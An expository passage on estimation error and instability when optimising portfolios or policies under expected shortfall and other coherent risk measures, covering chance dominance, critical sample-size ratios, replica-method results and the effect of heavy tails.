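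1. A failing list has a first place where the Bs lead by one. Up to that place it contains some number k of As and k + 1 Bs, which leaves T − k As and T − k − 1 Bs for the rest.
2. Swap every letter after that place. The whole list now has T − 1 As and T + 1 Bs.
3. Every list with T − 1 As and T + 1 Bs comes from exactly one failing list. The Bs must take the lead somewhere in it, and swapping the letters after the first such place restores the original.

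There are therefore C(2T, T − 1) failing lists, a share T/(T + 1) of the total, so B dominates with probability 1/(T + 1). With T = 2, B dominates in two of the six lists, AABB and ABAB. The probability is 20% with four cases and still 4.8% with 20 cases, whereas the probability of dominance case by case with 20 cases is about one in a million.

This count assumes that the policies face separate cases. If they face the same cases, and results depend far more on the difficulty of the case than on the choice of policy, the cases rank in the same order from worst result to best under both policies. Rank-by-rank dominance then requires dominance in every case, and its probability falls towards 2^−T.

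If policy B dominates policy A at every rank, B's sampled ES cannot be higher than A's, because ES depends only on the sorted losses. The same is true of every law-invariant coherent measure, meaning one that assigns the same risk to any two outcomes with the same distribution (Aktürk and Ararat, 2020, *Portfolio optimization with two coherent risk measures*). Reordering B's losses so that its worst is paired with A's worst, its second worst with A's second worst, and so on does not change B's score. B's loss is then no higher than A's in any pair, so monotonicity requires that B's score be no higher than A's.

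Chance dominance on a menu is an extreme case of the ranking errors that sampled scores produce anyway. If A and B are equally good, B has the lower sampled ES half the time by symmetry. With 20 separate cases for each policy, B dominates A at every rank in about one in ten of those wins. The team cannot discover such a lucky win by trying another confidence level or another coherent, law-invariant measure, because none of them will rank A strictly ahead of B. But the team still deploys B and bears B's true risk, as it would after any other lucky win.

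### Two assets and two straight lines

Mixtures with negative weights are different, because the optimiser can act on the difference between two options as well as on the options themselves. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits show this with two assets and two observations, using maximal loss, the worst loss in the sample. Sampled ES equals maximal loss whenever the tail holds no more than one case.

Suppose asset 1 loses 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, and asset 2 loses 1 and then 2. With weight w on asset 1 and 1 − w on asset 2, the losses in the two cases are

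y₁ = 1 + 2w and y₂ = 2 − w.

One line rises with w and the other falls, so the larger of the two traces a V. The bottom of the V is at w = ⅓, where both losses are 5/3. This mix is better than either asset alone, and the investor has an ordinary optimum.

If we change one number, so that asset 1 also loses 3 in the second case, the second line becomes y₂ = 2 + w, and both lines rise with w. Lowering w then always lowers both losses, so there is no best mixture. At w = −10, the investor has sold 10 units of asset 1 short and holds 11 of asset 2, and the losses are −19 and −8, which are gains. At w = −1,000, the worst result in the sample is a gain of 998.

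The two lines slope the same way exactly when one asset did better in both cases. Kondor, Pafka and Nagy (2005) noted in *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures* that this happens half the time if the returns are independent standard normal variables. The coin-toss calculation also gives ½, because each asset has a 2^−2 chance of doing better in both cases.

### The theorem and its proof

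Kondor and Varga-Haszonits proved that the same thing happens with any number of options and any coherent measure. Suppose mixture u has a lower loss than mixture v in every sampled case, by at least c > 0. Adding a units of u to any mixture w and subtracting a units of v gives a new mixture whose weights still sum to one, because the additions and subtractions cancel. If L_w is the loss of w and D is the loss of u minus the loss of v, the new mixture's loss is L_w + aD.

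1. D is at most −c in every sampled case, so ρ(D) ≤ ρ(−c) by monotonicity. A zero loss has zero risk by positive homogeneity, and translation invariance then gives ρ(−c) = −c. Hence ρ(D) ≤ −c.
2. By subadditivity, ρ(L_w + aD) ≤ ρ(L_w) + ρ(aD).
3. By positive homogeneity, ρ(aD) = aρ(D) ≤ −ac.

Together, these give ρ(L_w + aD) ≤ ρ(L_w) − ac. The estimated risk falls by at least c for every unit added to a, and a has no limit. This holds for any mixture w, so no optimum exists. In the two-asset example the margins are 2 and 1, so c = 1, and the maximal loss 2 + w falls by 1 for each unit the investor shifts from asset 1 to asset 2.

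The proof uses all four axioms, and Kondor and Varga-Haszonits left open whether the problem is confined to coherent measures. A shorter argument, using only monotonicity and translation invariance, shows that it also affects other measures. Since D never exceeds −c, the loss L_w + aD never exceeds L_w − ac, so ρ(L_w + aD) ≤ ρ(L_w) − ac. VaR satisfies both axioms, so sampled VaR also has no minimum on these samples, although VaR is not subadditive.

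Kondor and Varga-Haszonits call it a paradox that the instability comes from an attractive feature of coherent measures. If u really beat v in every possible outcome, holding u and selling v would yield a riskless profit, and a risk measure should reward the investor for taking as much of it as possible. The measure responds correctly to the sample, but u dominates v there only by chance.

### When some cases tie

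The proof works only if u is better in every sampled case. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits state the theorem for a looser definition of strict dominance, which allows ties in all cases but one. With ties the theorem can fail. Suppose asset 1 loses 3 and then 2, while asset 2 loses 1 and then 2 as before. Asset 2 strictly dominates asset 1 by their definition, but the mixture loses 1 + 2w and then 2, so its maximal loss has a minimum of 2, reached at every w up to ½. The proof fails at its first step because D is zero in the tied case, which makes its maximal loss zero rather than negative.

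The theorem still holds for ES with a wider tail when there are a few ties. None of D's values is positive, so its sampled ES is negative if there are fewer tied cases than cases in the tail.

Varga-Haszonits and Kondor (2008), in *The instability of downside risk measures*, restated the condition as the existence of a portfolio with positive returns in every observation. This closes the gap if that portfolio is the difference between u and v, whose weights sum to zero, but not if it is an ordinary portfolio, whose weights sum to one. For example, if one asset returns 1 and then 3, and another returns 3 and then 1, both gain in every observation, but maximal loss still has a minimum at equal weights.

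When returns are continuous, mixtures u and v chosen before seeing the data tie with probability zero. An optimiser chooses them after seeing the data, so it could find pairs that tie in some cases. But Prüser, Kondor and Engel (2021) point out in *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* that the loose condition, which allows ties, can be met exactly when the strict one can, unless the sampled points line up in a special way. If u ties with v in a few cases and wins the rest, a tiny change to its weights can turn the ties into wins without losing any of the others.

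Real loss data often contain ties, because many systems record only pass or fail. Suppose two equally good options each fail independently in 1% of cases. Over 20 cases, there is about an 82% chance that the second option never fails where the first passes, but in most of those samples neither option fails. The second strictly dominates the first by the loose definition about 15% of the time, compared with one in a million for continuous losses. A team that logs only failures should therefore expect this kind of dominance often and treat it as very weak evidence that one option is better.

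### How often ten options contain a dominating mixture

For maximal loss, strict dominance in every case is also necessary for the optimum to disappear. If maximal loss has no lower limit, some mixture's worst loss is below the smallest loss of any single option in any case, so that mixture beats every option in every case. The probability that optimisation fails is therefore exactly the probability that some mixture dominates another.

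This probability has an exact formula, which Kondor and colleagues published without a detailed proof. Prüser and colleagues later derived it from a result by Cover on dividing points with a plane. In each of the T sampled cases, the last option's loss minus each other option's loss gives the coordinates of a point in N − 1 dimensions. Some shift of weight from the last option to the others lowers the loss in every case exactly when all T points lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. The formula gives the probability that they do.

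If the distribution of the differences is symmetric about zero, each point is as likely to fall at its mirror image as where it did. We can therefore fix the T lines through the origin and toss a coin for each to decide on which side its point falls, which gives 2^T equally likely patterns. Let M(T, d) be the number of patterns in d dimensions that put all the points on one side of some plane. When we add another point, every earlier pattern extends in at least one way, and it extends in both ways if a suitable plane can pass through the new point. Planes that must pass through the new point have one dimension less to move in, so

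M(T + 1, d) = M(T, d) + M(T, d − 1).

The solution is M(T, d) = 2 × [C(T − 1, 0) + C(T − 1, 1) + … + C(T − 1, d − 1)]. Setting d = N − 1 and dividing by 2^T gives

P(some mixture dominates another) = [C(T − 1, 0) + … + C(T − 1, N − 2)] / 2^(T−1).

This is the chance of getting at most N − 2 heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With N = 2 it reduces to 2^(1−T), the chance that either of two options dominates the other.

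With ten options and 20 cases, the probability is the chance of at most eight heads in 19 tosses, which is 169,766/2¹⁹, or about 32%. With 40 cases, it is the chance of at most eight heads in 39 tosses, about 0.015%, or one sample in 6,800.

| Cases T, with N = 10 | Samples in which some mixture dominates another |
|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | 100% |
| 10 | 99.8% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 18 | 50% |
| 20 | 32% |
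| 25 | 7.6% |
| 30 | 1.2% |
| 40 | 0.015% |

Mixing accounts for nearly all of this. A menu of the same ten options has 90 ordered pairs, and with 20 cases each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of case-by-case dominance. The chance that some option dominates another is therefore below 0.01%. An optimiser that can choose any weights finds dominance several thousand times as often, because it searches every weighted combination of the ten.

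The drop becomes steeper as the problem grows. With 100 options and 400 cases, the ratio N/T is the same as with ten options and 40 cases, but the probability is below one in a billion billion. For very large N and T, the probability jumps from zero to one as N/T rises past ½, the critical ratio for maximal loss. The critical ratio for ES is lower and depends on α.

The formula holds for elliptical returns, a family that includes the normal distribution and some with heavier tails, provided all the options have the same expected return. Kondor and colleagues argue that correlations make no difference, since stretching or rotating the cloud of points cannot change whether they all lie on one side of a plane. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) weakens the assumptions further, showing that the underlying geometric formula, due to Wendel, needs only that reversing any of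 the points leaves their joint distribution unchanged, apart from certain degenerate samples. The cases therefore need not be independent, so calm and turbulent periods may come in clusters. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that for some discrete distributions, coincidences among the points make Wendel's formula inaccurate by only an exponentially small amount.

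When losses are not symmetric, sample dominance occurs at least as often as the table shows. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) cites a result by Wagner and Welzl that, among all distributions with a density, the symmetric ones give independent points the smallest chance of all lying on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. Some of the dominance under skewed losses may be genuine, however, if the options really differ.

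### Why ES can fail without dominance

The table gives a lower bound on the failure rate of every coherent measure, because they all fail when one mixture dominates another in every case. The bound is exact for ES when the tail holds a single case, as it does with 20 cases at α = 0.95. When the tail holds more cases, ES can have no minimum even if no mixture dominates another.

With four cases and α = 0.5, the tail is the worst two. Asset 1 loses 3, 6, 6 and 7, and asset 2 loses 4, 3, 2 and 2. Neither dominates, because asset 1 did better in the first case. An investor who holds 1 + a units of asset 2 and sells a units of asset 1 loses 4 + a, 3 − 3a, 2 − 4a and 2 − 5a. For positive a, the worst two cases are the first and second, and their average loss is 3.5 − a. ES therefore falls without limit as a grows, even though the loss in the first case grows too. At a = 100, the investor loses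 104 in the first case and gains 297 in the second. The sample contains the bad outcome, but ES averages it with the gain, so the measured risk is −96.5.

Maximal loss does have a minimum of 3.75 on these data, reached by putting three quarters of the money in asset 2 and the rest in asset 1.

The difference arises because ES, in its reweighting form, caps the weight of any one case. If a permitted reweighting gives every option the same expected loss m, every mixture also has expected loss m under it, so sampled ES cannot fall below m. If no permitted reweighting does this, sampled ES has no lower limit, by linear programming duality. In the example, a weight of ¾ on the first case and ¼ on the second gives both assets an expected loss of 3.75. Maximal loss permits any weights, so its minimum is 3.75. ES at α = 0.5 allows a weight of at most ½ on a single case, and no reweighting within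 that cap gives the two assets the same expected loss. Lowering α tightens the cap, so on a given sample it can remove an optimum but never create one.

### When the true risk has no minimum either

Sometimes sampled ES falls without limit because true ES does. For normal losses, the ES of a mixture is its mean loss plus φ times its standard deviation, where φ is 2.06 at α = 0.95. Let s be the highest ratio of expected gain to standard deviation among positions whose weights sum to zero. Aktürk and Ararat prove that exactly one mixture minimises ES if φ > s, and that ES has no lower limit if φ < s. If φ = s, ES has a finite lower limit that no mixture reaches. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor found the same threshold for the existence of an optimum.

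With two independent assets that each have a standard deviation of 1, s is the difference between their expected losses divided by √2, so it exceeds 2.06 only if one asset is better on average by more than 2.9 standard deviations. That is a very large advantage for a single pair, but small advantages can add up over many assets.

Herdegen and Khan (2020), in *Mean-$\rho$ portfolio selection and $\rho$-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, study the same problem with a riskless asset. They compare φ with the market's highest Sharpe ratio, the expected return above the riskless rate per unit of standard deviation. If that ratio is 2.5, the investor can raise expected return and lower ES without limit at any confidence level below about 98.4%, including the 97.5% that banking rules use. They also prove that this can happen with any risk measure less conservative than the worst possible loss,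 even in a market that offers no riskless profit.

More data removes the problem when it is spurious, but cannot help in these cases, because the true risk has no minimum. The two are easy to tell apart in theory if all the options have the same expected loss. Every mixture then has that expected loss too, and ES is never below the mean, so true ES has a lower limit. All the failures in the table for ten options are therefore spurious.

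### False dominance classification

Some econometricians study investors who deliberately look for dominance. They use second-order stochastic dominance, in which one portfolio dominates another if every investor who prefers more money to less and dislikes risk finds it at least as good. This is equivalent to having an ES no higher at every confidence level. On a sample, it is a weaker condition than dominance at every rank, because a smaller worst loss can make up for a larger third-worst loss. It therefore occurs by chance at least as often.

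Arvanitis (2025), in *Norm Constrained Empirical Portfolio Optimization with Stochastic Dominance*, considers an investor who picks the best portfolio among those that dominate a benchmark in the sample. Arvanitis calls the error of picking a portfolio whose dominance is spurious "false dominance classification". Under fairly general conditions, the probability of this error goes to zero as the sample grows, but an investor with a fixed number of observations needs to know the probability at that sample size.

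Arvanitis bounds it by adding a penalty, ξ times the distance between the portfolio's weights and the benchmark's. If the penalised problem still has suitable solutions that strictly dominate the benchmark, the penalty amounts to requiring the chosen portfolio to dominate under every distribution within Wasserstein distance ξ of the sample, not only on the sample itself. (The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.) If the true distribution lies within that range, the dominance is real, and known inequalities limit the chance that it lies outside.

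With d assets, T observations and a penalty just above a threshold, the probability of false dominance is at most exp(−cT^(1−2/d)) for large enough T. An investor who relies on this bound to keep the probability at or below δ therefore needs at least (ln(1/δ)/c)^(d/(d−2)) observations. The constant c depends on the unknown distribution, though Arvanitis suggests ways to estimate some of the quantities that determine it. The proof assumes independent observations and very light tails, which excludes returns with tails as heavy as the log-normal distribution's.

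The threshold falls slowly as the number of observations T grows, in proportion to T^(−1/d) for d assets. With ten assets, halving it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many observations. While the threshold remains high, the investor must either accept a heavy penalty for moving away from the benchmark or give up the guarantee.

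## How much data does optimising over mixtures need?

At α = 0.975, an investor who mixes 100 equally good assets needs more than about 200 sampled cases for sampled ES to have a minimum at all, and about 3,500 to bring the true ES of the chosen mixture within 10% of the lowest possible. Both figures come from theory that treats the number of options N and the number of cases T as large.

The theory uses a deliberately simple test in which the N options have independent standard normal losses. No option is better than another, and the best mixture gives each a weight of 1/N. Its loss has a standard deviation of 1/√N. Any other mixture has a larger standard deviation, and its true ES is larger in the same proportion. In this section, the error is the percentage by which the true ES of the chosen mixture exceeds that of equal weights.

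Sampling luck does not change the true risk of the option chosen from a menu of equally good ones, but it raises the true risk of an optimised mixture by making the weights uneven, which reduces the benefit of diversification.

### Why the ratio N/T governs the error

Suppose the investor starts from equal weights and moves some weight from certain options to others. There are N − 1 independent directions for such moves. Let a be the size of a move, measured by the standard deviation of the loss it adds, and let φ be the ES of a standard normal loss. When N/T is small, the error in each direction is easy to estimate:

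1. The added loss is independent of the loss from equal weights, so the true ES becomes φ√(1/N + a²). This has its minimum at a = 0, with curvature φ√N.
2. The sampled ES has a random slope at a = 0, equal to the average added loss over the (1 − α)T cases in the tail. The variance of that slope is 1/((1 − α)T).
3. The sampled minimum therefore lies at about a = −slope/curvature, and a² averages 1/(φ²N(1 − α)T).

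The N − 1 directions each add this amount to the variance of the mixture, which was 1/N. For large N, this gives

(true ES of the chosen mixture / lowest true ES)² ≈ 1 + k × N/T, where k = 1/(φ²(1 − α)).

Each direction contributes an error proportional to 1/T, and there are about N directions, so the total error depends only on the ratio N/T. At α = 0.975, φ is 2.34 and k is about 7.3. With ten cases per option, the approximation gives √1.73 ≈ 1.32, an error of about 32%, while the full calculation gives 28%.

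### Finding the boundary by simulation

Kondor and colleagues set out to measure this error by simulation. They drew normal returns and found the mixture with the lowest sampled ES by solving the linear programme that follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Its variables are the N weights, a cutoff t and one excess u for each case. The programme minimises

t + (sum of the T excesses) / ((1 − α)T),

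subject to three conditions: the weights sum to one, no excess is negative, and each excess is at least the mixture's loss in that case minus t. With 100 options and 400 cases, there are 501 variables and 801 constraints.

Kondor and colleagues unexpectedly found that some samples had no solution even at small N/T, so they first had to map where solutions exist. They counted how often the programme had one for different values of N, T and α. At a fixed α, the share of samples with a solution falls as N/T rises, much as it does for maximal loss. For maximal loss, they approximate the fall by a normal curve whose standard deviation in N/T is 1/(2√T), which is 0.05 with 100 cases and 0.005 with 10,000.

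Physicists call the jump at the critical ratio a phase transition, and a plot of that ratio against α a phase diagram. Kondor and colleagues traced the critical ratio from α = 1, where it is ½, down to an α of about 0.3, below which their simulations became too slow.

### Calculating it with replicas

Ciliberti, Kondor and Mézard (2006), in *On the Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, calculated the whole boundary with a method from statistical physics. They treat the quantity that the programme minimises as the energy E of an imaginary physical system. They define Z as the integral of e^(−γE) over all the weights, cutoffs and excesses that satisfy the constraints, where γ is the inverse of the temperature. As γ grows, the states with the lowest energy dominate the integral, so −(ln Z)/γ approaches the minimum of E.

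Every sample of returns has its own Z. To find the typical minimum, Ciliberti and colleagues need the average of ln Z over all samples. Taking the logarithm of the average Z would be easier, but rare samples with an enormous Z could dominate the result. The replica method uses the slope, at n = 0, of the average of Zⁿ, which equals the average of ln Z. If n is a whole number, Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the same problem with the same data, and its average can be calculated when returns are normally distributed.

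The next step, the unproved one, takes a formula derived for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and applies it to values of n close to zero. A function's values at the whole numbers do not determine its values in between. For example, adding a multiple of sin(πn) leaves the function unchanged at every whole number but changes its slope at zero. The calculation also assumes that all replicas behave alike and that the minimum cost per option hardly varies between large samples.

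Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, acknowledge that they have no proof of this step for ES, although mathematicians have proved the method's results for related models in physics. They consider an error unlikely because the problem is convex with a single minimum, and their simulations agreed with the calculation throughout. Even with only 50 options, the simulations fell almost exactly on the theoretical curve for a 5% error. Ciliberti and colleagues checked the boundary separately by setting a lower limit of −W on every weight and counting a sample as having a solution only if the weights stayed finite as W grew. At α = 0.8, the share of samples with a solution moved slowly towards a jump near the calculated ratio of 0.4945.

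For normal losses, the boundary also follows from a theorem that does not use the replica method. Sampled ES has no lower limit exactly when some shift of weights between options has a negative sampled ES. Each shift produces a list of T changes in loss. The lists with an ES of zero or less form a convex cone, meaning that adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another list in the cone. The lists the optimiser can produce form a randomly oriented subspace of N − 1 dimensions.

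*Living on the edge* (2013) proves that such a subspace is likely to meet a fixed cone if the subspace's dimension plus the cone's "statistical dimension" exceeds T, and unlikely to meet it if the sum is smaller. The statistical dimension is the average squared length of a standard normal vector after projection onto the cone. For maximal loss, the cone contains the lists with no positive entries. Projection replaces the positive half of the entries with zeros, which leaves an average squared length of T/2. The optimum therefore disappears once N − 1 exceeds about T/2. The same calculation with the larger cone for ES leads to the replica method's equations for the boundary. Solving them gives these values:

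| Confidence level α | Critical ratio N/T | Minimum cases per option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (maximal loss) | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.494 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.463 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.337 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.176 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 29 |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

At α = 0.9 the critical ratio is below ½ by less than 0.00001, so for the confidence levels people use in practice, the boundary is effectively two cases per option.

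Below the boundary a solution exists, but it may be very poor. In both the simulations and the calculation, the ratio of the chosen mixture's true ES to the lowest possible grows as the −½ power of the distance to the boundary, so the ratio doubles when the distance falls to a quarter. For maximal loss, Caccioli and colleagues find that this ratio is about 0.71/√(½ − N/T) near the boundary, which is 7 at N/T = 0.49 and 14 at N/T = 0.4975. Ciliberti and colleagues add that the response of the weights to a change in a single recorded return also grows without limit. According to Kondor (2014), in *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall*, non-normal returns may shift the boundary but leave the exponent of −½ unchanged.

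### Why using more of the data can make it fail sooner

The critical ratio falls as α is lowered. This surprised Kondor and colleagues, who had expected the optimisation to become more stable because a lower α puts more of the sample into the tail average.

The reason is clearest at α = 0, where ES is the average loss over the whole sample. However large the sample, two options with continuous losses never have exactly the same sampled average, so the investor can always lower the portfolio's average loss by selling more of the option with the higher average and buying more of the other.

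At a low but positive α, ES still depends heavily on the average. For a normal loss, the weight on the standard deviation, φ, falls from 2.06 at α = 0.95 to 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 0.195 at α = 0.1. All the options have the same true mean, but their sampled means differ by chance. By combining these differences, the optimiser can find a shift of weights with a sampled average gain of about √(N/T) standard deviations. If this gain exceeds φ, the shift has a negative ES and the minimum disappears, so the boundary should be near N/T = φ². At α = 0.1, this rule gives about 0.038, close to the calculated 0.034. The rule is too crude at high α, where ES depends on a few extreme cases that a normal curve fitted to the whole sample does not describe well.

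The intuition that more data helps is still partly right, because the boundary and the size of the error respond differently to α. When Kondor and colleagues kept N/T at ¼ and lowered α from 1, the error fell to a minimum, then rose until it diverged at the boundary. In the approximation for small N/T, the coefficient k follows the same pattern, falling from 7.3 at α = 0.975 to about 2.5 near α = 0.73, then rising to 3.1 at α = 0.5. An investor with plenty of data can therefore reduce the error by moving from α = 0.975 to 0.9, with almost no change in the critical ratio.

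### How many cases a given accuracy takes

Caccioli and colleagues extended the calculation from the boundary to the whole region where solutions exist. They published the number of cases per option, T/N, needed to keep the error at a chosen level. These are some of their figures:

| Error | α = 0.7 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.95 | α = 0.975 | α = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 27 | 33 | 47 | 72 | 83 |
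| 10% | 14 | 14 | 17 | 24 | 35 | 40 |
| 15% | 10 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 25 |
| 25% | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With 100 options at α = 0.975, the investor needs 7,200 cases for a 5% error, 3,500 for 10% and 1,200 for 25%. If each case is one trading day, 7,200 cases take 28.8 years and 3,500 take 14. With k = 7.3, the approximation agrees well for the two smaller errors, giving √(1 + 7.3 × 100/7,200) ≈ 1.05 for 7,200 cases and √(1 + 7.3 × 100/3,500) ≈ 1.10 for 3,500.

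So many cases are needed because only the tail, the worst 2.5%, counts directly. At the boundary, with 200 cases, the tail contains five. With 1,200 cases it contains 30, which the optimiser uses to set 99 free weights. Even with 3,500 cases it contains only about 88.

The weights are much less accurate than the ES. Caccioli and colleagues find that the estimated weights follow a normal distribution around their true value. With 100 equally good options, each weight should be 1%. When the error in ES is 10%, the standard deviation of the weights is about 0.46 percentage points. When the error is 25%, it is 0.75 percentage points, and about nine of the options get negative weights.

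Caccioli and colleagues conclude that nobody should use ES to optimise portfolios. That is fair for plain sampled ES with hundreds of assets and only a few years of data, but too strong for smaller problems. According to the table, ten options need about 720 cases to reach a 5% error, which is less than three years of daily returns. This figure is only a rough guide, because the theory behind it is for large N.

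### The lowest estimate comes just before failure

An investor who does not know the true distribution sees only the in-sample ES of the chosen mixture, not its true ES. Caccioli and colleagues' equations give the average of each. Solving them at α = 0.975 produces the following figures, scaled so that the best mixture has a true ES of 1.

| Cases per option T/N | N/T | In-sample ES | Out-of-sample ES |
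|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 1.46 |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 2.35 |
| 2.04 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 7.11 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | no limit |

With ten cases per option, the chosen mixture's estimated (in-sample) ES is 30% below the lowest true ES any mixture can achieve, while its true (out-of-sample) ES is 28% above it. The optimism gap is therefore 0.58 times that lowest ES. With 2.04 cases per option, the chosen mixture's true ES is more than 90 times its estimate. In-sample ES reaches zero at the same boundary where out-of-sample ES diverges, and near that boundary the two are inversely proportional.

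The two values diverge because the optimiser takes ever larger positive and negative positions to exploit chance differences between options. In the sample, gains on some options offset losses on others almost perfectly, so the tail looks mild. On fresh data, the gains and losses no longer offset each other, but the positions are still large. The sampled VaR of the chosen mixture also falls towards zero at α = 0.975, so the investor would not detect the problem by checking VaR as well.

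An investor who compares sets of options by their minimum in-sample ES will therefore tend to favour the sets with the fewest cases per option. Suppose two sets have the same true risk, but one has 20 cases per option and the other has five. The second will appear about 37% safer (0.53 against 0.83), although the mixture chosen from it is about 25% riskier than the one chosen from the first.

### What the figures cover

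All these results allow weights of any size, positive or negative. Banning negative weights guarantees that a solution exists, but Prüser and colleagues warn that maximal loss is still unreliable when data are scarce, and that there is no longer any divergence to reveal the problem.

The options in the test also do not really differ, so equal weights are best, optimisation can only do harm, and the error measures how much. When some options really are better, an optimised mixture may still beat equal weights despite a large error. If all the options have the same expected loss, correlations between normal losses do not change the relative error. Caccioli and colleagues find that requiring a minimum expected return further increases the amount of data needed, and their simulations show that heavy-tailed returns do too.

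Finally, the figures are averages over many samples, but an investor has only one. In simulations at α = 0.975 with 40 cases per option, Caccioli and colleagues found that the spread of errors around their average narrowed only slowly as the number of options rose from 25 to 200. Near the boundary, the error varies so much between samples of the same size that the average is a poor guide to the error in any one of them.

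## How do heavy tails and the structure of the sample change the answer?

The figure of 72 cases per option, for a 5% error at α = 0.975, assumes normal losses and independent cases. Heavier tails raise the number of cases a team needs, and similar cases reduce its effective sample size.

A tail is heavy, in the sense used here, if the probability of a large loss falls only as a power of its size:

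P(L > x) ≈ C × x^(−a) for large x.

The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. With a = 3, a loss twice as large is eight times as rare. If losses are normally distributed, a loss above four standard deviations is about 700 times as rare as one above two. The standard example in simulations is the Student distribution, a bell curve with power-law tails. With three degrees of freedom, its density falls as x^(−4), so its tail exponent is 3.

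### What the tail exponent decides

If a is 1 or less, the average loss in the tail is infinite, so ES does not exist. A team can still compute a sampled ES, but it will not converge to a finite value and tends to grow as the team adds cases.

When a > 1, more data does help. Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016) proved in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall* that sampled ES converges to true ES whenever the mean is finite. If the loss side of the distribution also has a finite variance, which requires a > 2, the error is approximately normal and shrinks as 1/√T. They need only a distribution that is continuous and strictly increasing at VaR, rather than the smooth density that Hong and colleagues assumed.

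For a between 1 and 2, the error shrinks at the slower rate T^(−(a−1)/a) and is no longer approximately normal. Holzmann and Klar (2015), in *Expectile Asymptotics*, proved that the errors of expectiles, a related family of risk measures, then follow a stable distribution, which is itself heavy-tailed. Sampled ES should behave similarly, since a few of the largest losses dominate it. Most samples then give a score somewhat too low, and a few give one far too high.

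The table shows why, for losses that follow an exact power law beyond VaR at α = 0.975. Half of all samples of 1,000 cases contain no loss beyond the one-in-1,443 level. The last column gives the share of true ES that comes from losses beyond that level.

| Tail | ES divided by VaR | Error shrinks as | Share of ES that half of samples miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.19 | T^(−1/2) | 4% |
| a = 3 | 1.5 | T^(−1/2) | 9% |
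| a = 2.5 | 1.67 | T^(−1/2) | 12% |
| a = 1.5 | 3 | T^(−1/3) | 30% |
| a = 1.1 | 11 | T^(−1/11) | 72% |

The second column follows from a formula in *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026), under which ES exceeds VaR by VaR/(a − 1) for a power tail. This excess stays the same fraction of VaR as α approaches 1, whereas for a normal tail it fades.

Heavy tails can greatly increase the number of cases needed to estimate ES, even when the variance is finite. At α = 0.975, the standard error of sampled ES, as a multiple of the true ES, is 1.37/√T for a normal loss and 4.53/√T for a Student loss with three degrees of freedom. A team scoring a single policy therefore needs about 11 times as many cases under the Student loss for the same relative accuracy. For VaR, it needs about 3.5 times as many. This agrees with a remark in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) that,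 with heavy tails and high confidence levels, the error in VaR is typically much smaller than the error in ES. *Robust Estimation and Inference for Expected Shortfall Regression with Many Regressors* (2022) adds that, even with finite variance, the plain tail average is not the best available estimator in the worst case.

### Mixing fifty options with Student losses

For mixtures, the replica calculation works only with normal losses, so Caccioli and colleagues used simulation to measure the effect of heavy tails. They gave 50 options independent Student losses and found how many cases were needed to keep the error at 5%. At α = 0.975, losses with three degrees of freedom required about 3.7 times as many cases as normal losses, or roughly 270 per option instead of 72. For 50 options, that is 13,300 trading days, or 53 years. With ten degrees of freedom, the number of cases needed was much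 closer to the number for normal losses. The effect of heavy tails grew quickly as α approached 1.

The multiple of 3.7 is well below the 11 for scoring a single policy. The 3.7 applies to the extra risk of a chosen mixture and the 11 to the inaccuracy of a score, so they measure different errors, but part of the difference probably comes from the mixing itself. The sum of 50 independent Student losses is closer to normal than any one of them, except very far out in the tail. The investor would not get this benefit from options that crash together.

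### Five indices in three markets

Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, simulated markets in which everything does crash together. (The published version is *Conditional value‐at‐risk in portfolio optimization* (2011).) They used five assets modelled on 299 months of returns from five US stock indices, and drew histories of 50, 200 and 400 months from three markets:

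- In the normal market, returns are jointly normal.
- In the exponential market, returns are normal except that in 5% of months all five indices suffer the same additional loss, which has an exponential tail and averages 10%.
- In the power-tail market, a shock also strikes in 5% of months. Each index moves by about five times its own standard deviation, multiplied by a common random factor with a tail exponent of 2.5.

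For each history, they found the portfolio with the lowest sampled ES at α = 0.99 and the one with the lowest sampled variance, then computed the true ES of both. They repeated this 50 times for each market and length. With 50 months, the worst 1% is half a month, so sampled ES is the loss in the worst month. Even at this length, N/T is only 0.1, far below the critical ratio, so the results show how large the error can be when a minimum does exist.

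In the normal market they also compared optimised portfolios with randomly drawn ones. The sampled ES of the random portfolios was slightly below their true ES on the whole, as expected from the estimate's downward bias, and the gap was generally larger for the optimised portfolios. The random draws were not uniform over all portfolios, so the size of the difference means little, but its direction is the one expected from the optimizer's curse.

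The table gives the range over the 50 repetitions in basis points a month (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point).

| Market | Months | True ES, lowest-variance portfolio | True ES, lowest-ES portfolio | Sampled ES, lowest-ES portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 465–560 | 465–723 | 165–380 |
| Normal | 200 | 463–481 | 466–657 | 314–494 |
| Normal | 400 | 463–472 | 464–562 | 377–497 |
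| Exponential | 50 | 2,298–2,391 | 2,204–11,120 | 188–4,706 |
| Exponential | 200 | 2,332–2,374 | 2,202–4,258 | 1,020–4,738 |
| Exponential | 400 | 2,339–2,376 | 2,194–2,876 | 1,240–3,439 |
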